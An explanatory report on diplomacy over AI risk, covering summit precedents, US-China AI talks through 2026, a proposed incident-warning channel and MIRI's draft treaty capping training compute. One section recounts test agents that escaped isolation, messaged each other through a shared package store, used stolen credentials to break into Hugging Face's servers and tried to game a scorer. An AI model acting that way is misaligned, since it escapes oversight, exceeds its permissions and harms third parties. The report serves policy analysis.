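# Summits of the major powers on AI risk: precedents, feasibility and who must take part

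## What leaders can settle at a summit, and what they would settle about AI

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government rather than their ministers or officials. Since the Second World War, leaders of rival powers have held summits to limit weapons, contain crises and settle economic disputes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen that November. The United States, China, Russia, India and other states have at times agreed to limit technologies they thought too dangerous, including nuclear and biological weapons. Some governments, scientists and campaigners now ask whether these states could do the same for the most advanced AI, while others doubt that they should try.

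Winston Churchill gave summits their name in 1950 (Oxford University Press, 2016), and people have used the term loosely ever since. *Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2021) counts 103 face-to-face meetings between the top leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia from 1943 to 2014, requiring little more than a handshake for a meeting to qualify. The first, at Tehran, lasted three days, and the last, between Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin, took about ten minutes. The fact that two leaders met therefore reveals very little, and a summit's importance depends on what the leaders can do there that their officials cannot.

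### What leaders can do that officials cannot

A finance minister can offer a tax cut and an energy minister can offer a change in oil policy, but only a head of government can promise both. That makes summits a natural place for package deals. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes one that leaders struck at Bonn in 1978.

The Western economies were then struggling after the first oil shock. Washington wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others grow, while Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, complained that the United States imported too much oil. At Bonn each side got much of what it wanted. Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national product, President Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. France and Britain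 went along with a round of world trade talks. The governments then carried out nearly all of these commitments.

Putnam's explanation is that each leader already had allies at home for the policy that foreigners were demanding, but too few to get it adopted. Schmidt's office and his Economics Ministry privately wanted the stimulus, but the Finance Ministry, the central bank's leadership and a coalition partner did not. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and let the other leaders push him into it. Much the same happened in Tokyo, where one Finance Ministry insider attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics.

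Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with domestic ministries, parties and lobbies at the same time, and a deal has to satisfy both. He concedes that it is hard to establish what the governments would have done without Bonn. If he is right, a summit can sway a government that is already divided over AI, but will probably do little to one that is united against restraint. Bonn is also a limited precedent for AI because the governments there were allies. Trump and Xi's September meeting covered a similar mixture of subjects. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists tariffs, coal purchases, military crisis talks and a line for reporting AI incidents. Neither government, however, described the AI item as a concession made in return for anything else.

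Leaders can also set deadlines. In the Stanley Foundation's *The Apex of Influence* (2012), Matthew Goodman, who had planned summits in the Obama White House, says leaders use them to open new issues, direct bureaucracies, set milestones and timelines, and press one another to act at home. But a deadline focuses officials only when a bargain is within reach. The same memo recalls that the leaders of the G20 group of large economies kept calling for negotiators to conclude the Doha Round of trade talks, which had produced almost nothing after more than ten years.

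Leaders seldom draft technical terms. Most high-level meetings give "solemn confirmation" to what negotiators have already agreed, according to SIEPS (2023), a Swedish institute for European policy studies. Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 followed thousands of hours of planning and several secret trips by his national security adviser, and his staff planned every detail of the communiqué, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Helsinki*. Critics think Nixon did worse in Moscow the same year. The Heritage Foundation's *Superpower Summitry and Its Perils* says his hurry to reach a nuclear arms deal led to loopholes that Moscow later used. Heritage is a conservative think tank critical of such deals, but its explanation is plausible because a president who has raised expectations does not want to return without an agreement.

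Officials would still have to draft much of an AI agreement, including which systems it covers, which tests count, and how bad an accident must be before one government tells another. When Trump and Xi agreed on their incident line, the White House did not say which agencies would run it or what sort of incident would justify using it, as the Arabic news site Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out.

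### Treaty, declaration and understanding

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. After signing a treaty, each state must usually ratify it, which means approving it under its own domestic procedure. The treaty enters into force and becomes binding once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II arms treaty in Vienna in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

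A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. In September 2026 leaders of more than 20 countries used one to urge binding safety measures for advanced AI, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. The call came from Norway and Finland and concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed it by November, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

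An informal understanding is looser still. Leaders agree in conversation, and each government gives its own account afterwards. These accounts can differ widely, as they did after the Shenzhen meeting. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he spoke only of a "major military operation" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions. Xinhua's wording covers far more than warfare and doesn't specify anything that either army must not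 do. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This form is attractive because two leaders can reach an understanding in an afternoon without asking any legislature, but either can drop it just as quickly.

### The risks, and the attack on Hugging Face

Diplomacy on AI risk focuses mainly on three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. The second is that states or private groups use AI to help them attack computer networks or carry out attacks with biological weapons. The third is military escalation, in which armed forces hand decisions to AI and an error or misread signal starts or widens a war.

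Loss of control was long the hardest of these to explain to a head of government, but it became easier after an incident in July 2026. The American company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, and it meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another during these tests. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks.

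OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They also used the store to get onto the internet, where one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them. From 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

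Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway. They mainly hoped to find information on Hugging Face's servers that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

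A government weighing this evidence should consider that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week in July, and did not see the company's own report before it came out. OpenAI could redact their text, though they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Because the models were running with weaker safeguards than the public versions have, the episode is poor evidence about products in ordinary use, but much better evidence that a leading developer can lose track of hundreds of its own agents for more than a week. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable skill soon.

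Before the September summit, Bessent said American and Chinese officials had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* links the proposed warning line to the Hugging Face attack and adds that Australia later reported an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that AI became a major topic at the UN General Assembly after incidents of this kind and warnings from company insiders. The attack was therefore one of several reasons governments took notice. A UN envoy counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 Assembly, up from three in 2017, but other developments over those nine years could also have contributed to the increase.

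### Four levels of agreement

Proposals for an AI agreement range from setting up a telephone hotline to halting AI development. They can be sorted into four levels by how much they require of a state.

Level 1 is communication and incident warnings. Governments tell one another when an AI system has caused a serious accident or been used in an attack. Each state gives up some secrecy about its own failures. A government must also learn of an incident before it can warn others. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, says both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the news on. In July, a government that relied on OpenAI to report the attack would have learned nothing for nine days after the agents got into the servers. There is little to inspect at this level, so a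 state finds out whether its rival is keeping the agreement when an incident comes to light in some other way.

At level 2, shared testing and safety standards, governments begin to constrain companies directly. The Norwegian and Finnish call belongs mostly at this level. Its signatories want mandatory safety tests and shared incident reports, and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A state that agrees can no longer let its companies release models whenever they like, and it may have to reveal some of what its best systems can do. Other parties would need to know that the developer ran the agreed tests on the model it actually released and reported the results honestly.

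A red line (level 3) is a use or capability of AI that states agree to forbid. They could, for example, ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Shenzhen understanding is a weak version of another red line. A state that accepts a red line gives up an option, often a military one, that a rival might secretly keep. Compliance is hard to check because it may depend on software and procedure. For example, a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that does not.

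Level 4 would limit the development of the most capable systems. Its advocates worry above all about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general; this report uses the older, narrower sense.) A state would give up the chance to develop superintelligence first, along with any wealth and military power that would follow, which is a very large sacrifice for a state that believes it is ahead. Inspectors would have to look mainly at compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a system. Compute is measured in operations, or FLOP, and the word also covers the chips themselves. Compliance would be harder to prove than under the testing agreements at level 2, where a government shows that its companies did what was agreed, because a government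 would have to show that nobody on its territory is breaking the limit in any data centre, known or hidden.

States need not reach these levels in order. Trump and Xi agreed on a red line of sorts before their governments had agreed on any shared test, probably because a red line that nobody checks requires very little of either state. A strict testing regime could easily require more of a state than a vague ban.

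### Four views of what to seek

Advocates of small steps would start with Washington and Beijing and with the lowest level; Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Advocates of a binding limit want states to stop the race to superintelligence by treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September calls at the UN but said the urgency required practical solutions. Supporters of rules made by many states want all countries to help set the terms. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. Opponents of a binding agreement think it would make the leading country lose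 its lead. Trump made this argument to reporters in September, when CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

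## The case for small steps between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, so an AI accident that alarms one of the two governments may well have begun in the other's country. Advocates of small steps want Washington and Beijing to start by warning each other of accidents, talking about risks and perhaps comparing ways of testing models. Neither side would have to give up chips, models or its position in the AI race to do this.

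Their first argument concerns mistaken retaliation. A government whose hospitals or power grid are attacked from servers in a rival country will want to know whether the rival's government ordered the attack. Now that AI agents can break into networks on their own, it may be that nobody ordered it and the rival's government did not know about it. Admitting this would be embarrassing, but would do the rival far less harm than a counterattack. Scott Bessent, who heads the American side in the talks, made a similar case in New York on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

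The second argument is that small steps prepare the two governments for stricter limits later. Before they can cap the training of AI systems or ban some use of them, they have to agree on what counts as an advanced system, know which office on the other side can answer a question, and be able to find out what their own companies are doing. A warning line needs much of this too, so building one brings the two states closer to limits that neither would accept today. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In Shanghai, Fudan University (2026) published a similar view, which called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and welcomed a "more pragmatic framework" for discussing AI.

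Small steps also don't require the two leaders to agree on how dangerous AI is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November and opposed any "globalist regulation". He has agreed to a warning line, though he is very unlikely to sign an agreement limiting AI while he holds that view.

The first and third arguments would hold even if nothing more ambitious followed. The second depends on whether talks between these two governments build habits, and there are now three years of talks to judge by.

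### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi took the first step at Woodside, California, in November 2023, when they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In its summary of the meeting, the American side said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese side, in its own summary, only listed a dialogue between the governments among the results.

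American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans, who came from the White House and the State Department, complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese, led by their Foreign Ministry, complained about American restrictions on technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

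In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the firmest in form of the two countries' agreements on AI, because both governments included it in their written summaries in very similar words. It was also easy to make, since the United States had already made human control its policy in 2022 and the statement included no way of checking what either army did. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little more cooperation followed until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

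The White House's summary of that visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef exports, rare earths and Iran but does not mention AI. During the visit, however, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following week, according to TAG24, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to the same thing two and a half years earlier. Guo described a broader purpose than Bessent had, speaking of governance and the well-being of the whole international community.

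The new dialogue began as part of the trade talks. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, in New York to discuss economic matters, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. One advantage of the change is that He and Bessent are senior enough to get a result to their leaders within days. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

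Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During the visit he told reporters instead that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In the same remarks, he said both that he and Xi had talked about AI at length and that they had not spent much time on it.

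The written results are clearer, although again there was no joint text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, according to which the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which has the same dialogue, month and channel but uses "AI" throughout. It adds that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

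The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Mint points out that this neither confirms nor denies Trump's account. The difference in wording is harmless while the governments are only talking, but it could matter once they write down which incidents the channel covers, because a lawyer could read "super intelligence incidents" much more narrowly than "AI-related incidents".

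In his 10 November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This would move beyond warnings towards shared testing, although comparing methods would not commit either government to using them.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Korea Times had taken the White House's November date to mean that meeting. Reuters and Bloomberg reports on Shenzhen mention no separate session on AI. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).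 If officials did hold a round on AI that month, neither government seems to have publicized it, and no results are public.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Vladimir Putin joined them afterwards for three-way talks. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent afterwards described an understanding on humans in military decisions, but according to VOA it appears in no written statement released after the talks.

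Shenzhen therefore went further than Lima in scope but was weaker in form. Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Shenzhen may cover every major military operation, but the only source for that is one official's description. Even an officer who approves a target in two seconds would satisfy a requirement for human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He worries that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

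The record supports the habit argument only modestly. Leaders announced an AI dialogue at Woodside, in Beijing and again in Washington, so the first one did not continue after the change of president. Some of its substance carried over, since human control has come up under both Biden and Trump. The 2026 talks have also moved faster than those of 2023 and 2024, from a promise in May to a first discussion and an agreed channel by September. An advocate could fairly reply that one round of talks in Geneva was too little to create a habit, and that the present series deserves more time.

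### How a warning would travel

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that even what the two sides would tell each other is unclear. Some people have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. An AI channel would be harder to make work in one respect, because a government usually knows what its own missiles are doing but may not know what a company's agents are doing.

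Suppose a company in California is testing an agent. The agent gets onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patients' records and the hospital starts turning ambulances away. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel should handle cases of this kind, and gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

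The hospital would probably notice before the company did. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. So the first message might well be a question from Beijing about whether the attacker is American, rather than a warning from Washington. The official who receives it would need a way to get an answer from several AI companies within hours.

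Paul Triolo's proposal that each government require its AI companies to report incidents would help here, but the Chengdu case suggests that the rule would also need to make companies search their records when the government asks. A company that has not noticed its agent's escape cannot report it, but it may find the evidence quickly once told where to look. China would need the same rule for the opposite case, in which a Chinese agent breaks into a hospital in Ohio.

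The governments would then need a threshold, and the experts VOA interviewed suggest different ones. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington should send a warning as soon as it learns that the agent is inside the hospital's network, even if every machine still works. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, so the warning might come only once patients were in danger. Triolo's rule gives the hospital more time but could produce many more calls. It might have obliged the United States to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, when no Chinese system had been harmed. The two governments could solve part of this problem with two thresholds, a low one for routine messages between technicians and a high one for urgent calls.

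Triolo would give the work to dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. That seems sensible for Chengdu, where the hospital needs to know how the agent got in and how to remove it. Sisson adds that if an incident touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the two leaders should contact each other quickly. Staff on duty would also need permission to send a first message without clearing it through several departments, because clearance could delay a warning by a week even if the line were open day and night.

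To protect the Chengdu hospital, the American side would have to describe the stolen passwords and the software flaw that the agent used. But the same flaw may exist in American hospitals, and a hostile agency could exploit the description. The warning would also reveal something about what the company's unreleased model can do. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The American side could limit the danger by sending only what the hospital needs to stop the attack and leaving out how the company built or trained the model. The two governments could also agree not to treat a warning as an admission of legal responsibility, since otherwise lawyers on both sides would advise silence.

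Beijing might not believe even a prompt and detailed message. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and a state that had launched a deliberate attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Beijing could test the claim by checking whether the agent stopped when the Americans said they had shut it down, and whether the passwords they supplied matched those in the hospital's logs. A false claim would be harder to keep up if the caller had to give this kind of help. The channel is therefore likely to work best for real accidents, which is what its advocates mainly want it for.

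Bessent has also mentioned dangers that neither government would have caused. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports his remark that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. If a criminal group used the same stolen model to attack hospitals in both countries, each government would have an obvious reason to tell the other what it knew. These cases may be the easiest to begin with, because neither government would have to admit fault.

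### Scientists and former officials

Scholars, scientists and former officials of rival states do some of the groundwork for official talks in unofficial dialogues, where they don't speak for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began one on AI and national security in 2019. The best-known series between scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

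The scientists have been willing to go much further than the governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research into how parties to an agreement can verify that the others are keeping it.

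Such meetings are clearly useful for floating ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to make an offer, and for working out technical definitions before negotiators need them. Their influence on governments is much harder to judge. The Lima statement dealt with a subject that Chinese and American experts had already discussed for years, but it also matched existing American policy, so Biden's officials had little need for outsiders to suggest it. The scientists' agreement is also weak evidence of what their governments would accept, because organisers invite people who already worry about AI risk, and signing does not require those people to give up a military advantage.

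Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre told AFP, in the report that TAG24 carried, that the two sides could use the official talks to share experience of managing AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment. He also suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

### Whether talk replaces action

Talks can become a substitute for action. A government under pressure over AI can point to its dialogue with the other side while it leaves its own companies alone, and its rival can use the same dialogue to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing was seeking time and hoping to avoid new American tariffs and export controls. Bessent said in June that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*,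 2026). If he believes that, he has little reason to let the talks slow American developers.

New US rules tested goodwill three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can still rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting this remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, 2026). The Straits Times adds that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and that Bessent's Treasury and the State Department had helped to draft the rules. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, was thus also working on the latest attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

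A critic would conclude that the talks are not restraining the rivalry at all, since months of dialogue could not even delay a new restriction until after the summit. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings, but he told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change the relationship in substance.

Advocates of small steps can answer that they claim only that two rivals can warn each other of accidents while competing as hard as before. The chip rule episode is mildly encouraging on this point, because China did not cancel the summit or drop AI from the agenda. Xi met Trump at the airport, which according to Ng he had not done for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012, and his government promised more cooperation on AI in its summary. Bessent also separated safety measures from competition,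 telling CNBC that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

The evidence for this reply is thin, though. China had several other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including the January deadline for the trade truce and the hope of stopping further controls. If CSIS is right about Beijing's motives, Beijing could lose patience once it concludes that talking does not prevent new restrictions. The channel has also required no sacrifice from either government so far, because neither has used it to send a warning. Using it will be harder when one government has to admit an embarrassing accident to the other, perhaps in the same week as a new sanction.

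The limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, said Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, VOA reports. He thought any cooperation was difficult because the American lead is large enough to be worth protecting but small enough for China to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, the talks are not displacing a stronger agreement, because none was available.

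That defence is weaker for measures each country could take on its own. Washington and Beijing can each require their AI companies to report accidents without the other's permission, and the channel can hardly work until both do. New reporting laws in the two countries would be better evidence of progress than another announcement of a dialogue. Such laws would still leave companies free to build more capable systems as fast as they can, which is why people who expect superintelligence within a few years want states to negotiate a limit now.

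## The case for a binding limit on superintelligence

A government can decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, but supporters of a treaty against superintelligence doubt that any government could control a system far more capable than its builders. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a magazine article from June 2026, describes such systems as agents that would pursue their own objectives, rather than as tools. If that is right, the country that builds one first would suffer the same disaster as every other country. American and Chinese leaders would then share a reason to stop, however little they trust each other.

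Supporters of a binding limit argue that the measures Washington and Beijing are discussing come too late. Governments use a warning line after something has gone wrong, which may save a hospital's network but doesn't help if the accident is irreversible. Safety standards work only if testers can recognise a dangerous system before it acts. One country can't solve the problem by holding back, either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

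Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They don't ask leaders to share that expectation. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that even a 10 percent chance is far above the risk governments tolerate in the nuclear industry.

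But the claim that all states share an interest depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. A president who thinks his own scientists have a 90 percent chance of controlling it sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of a decisive lead over every rival. Some leaders would take that gamble, especially if they expected a rival to take it first. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to win the technical argument about control before the diplomatic one. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and Trump's remarks in November 2026 suggest that he still isn't.

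### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article I of MIRI's fifteen-article draft treaty bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone do so on their territory. It also requires them to prevent work that brings superintelligence materially closer. Articles II and IV turn these obligations into limits on the compute a developer may use to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
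|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers need approval in advance and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A hundred times as many chips would reach that limit in about a week. Article V therefore gives members 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Under Articles VI and VII, inspectors track new chips from the factory and check how declared chips are used.

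The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train larger successors.

MIRI set the limit below the frontier because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, and the cap would lose most of its effect. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well, including work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered small clusters. Researchers could still work on specialised uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Article IX requires each member to penalise forbidden research, and has American and Chinese officials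 interview researchers who used to work in the field. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

They also admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such a restriction could face a legal challenge in the United States, where the closest precedent is a rule that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which planned to publish the workings of the hydrogen bomb.

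### Who inspects, and how the ban could end

Article III puts the United States and China in charge. They are the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. A training run between the two limits can begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing.

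Under Article X, any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to give inspectors access, though no country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. Under the consensus rule, however, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. The draft only partly makes up for this, by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. Article XI gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself, but any finding against the United States or China would again need that country's consent.

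Member states may sell AI chips to one another, but may sell them to non-members only if the technical body authorises it. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, although the drafters say members could stop that too.

Article XII goes much further by allowing members to impose sanctions on any state, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they may sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. A state that never joined has also made no promise not to retaliate. If it had nuclear weapons, the threat would be either empty or extremely dangerous. Faulty intelligence could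 also start a war over a data centre that was not being used to build superintelligence. MIRI replies that states already act this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that written rules make abuse less likely.

The treaty has several ways to loosen its limits. The technical body can allow larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Article XIII lets it test the models that members train and check whether the limits are still appropriate. The body's head can change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the Council must approve the change within thirty days. Under Article XIV, amendments need only the Council's consensus, and other members can merely recommend them. Members would review the whole treaty every three years.

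Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. It can still be attacked under Article XII if it tries to build superintelligence after leaving.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The articles set no such test, so Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even if nearly every scientist thought the problem solved. The drafters accept this risk because a short halt may end before the research is done, and leaders can always shorten a long one.

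### Banning something nobody has built

One objection is that states cannot ban superintelligence without defining it. Article II defines it as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a system against that definition, and a developer could always claim that its next model would not meet it.

The drafters reply that inspectors would never need to apply the definition. Under the same article, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count the operations used in training. The drafters would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

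This answers the legal objection, but it would also block much AI development besides superintelligence. The upper limit in MIRI's draft would stop companies from training many ordinary general-purpose models, because nobody can tell beforehand which large model will prove dangerous. By contrast, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban would leave other AI development free to continue.

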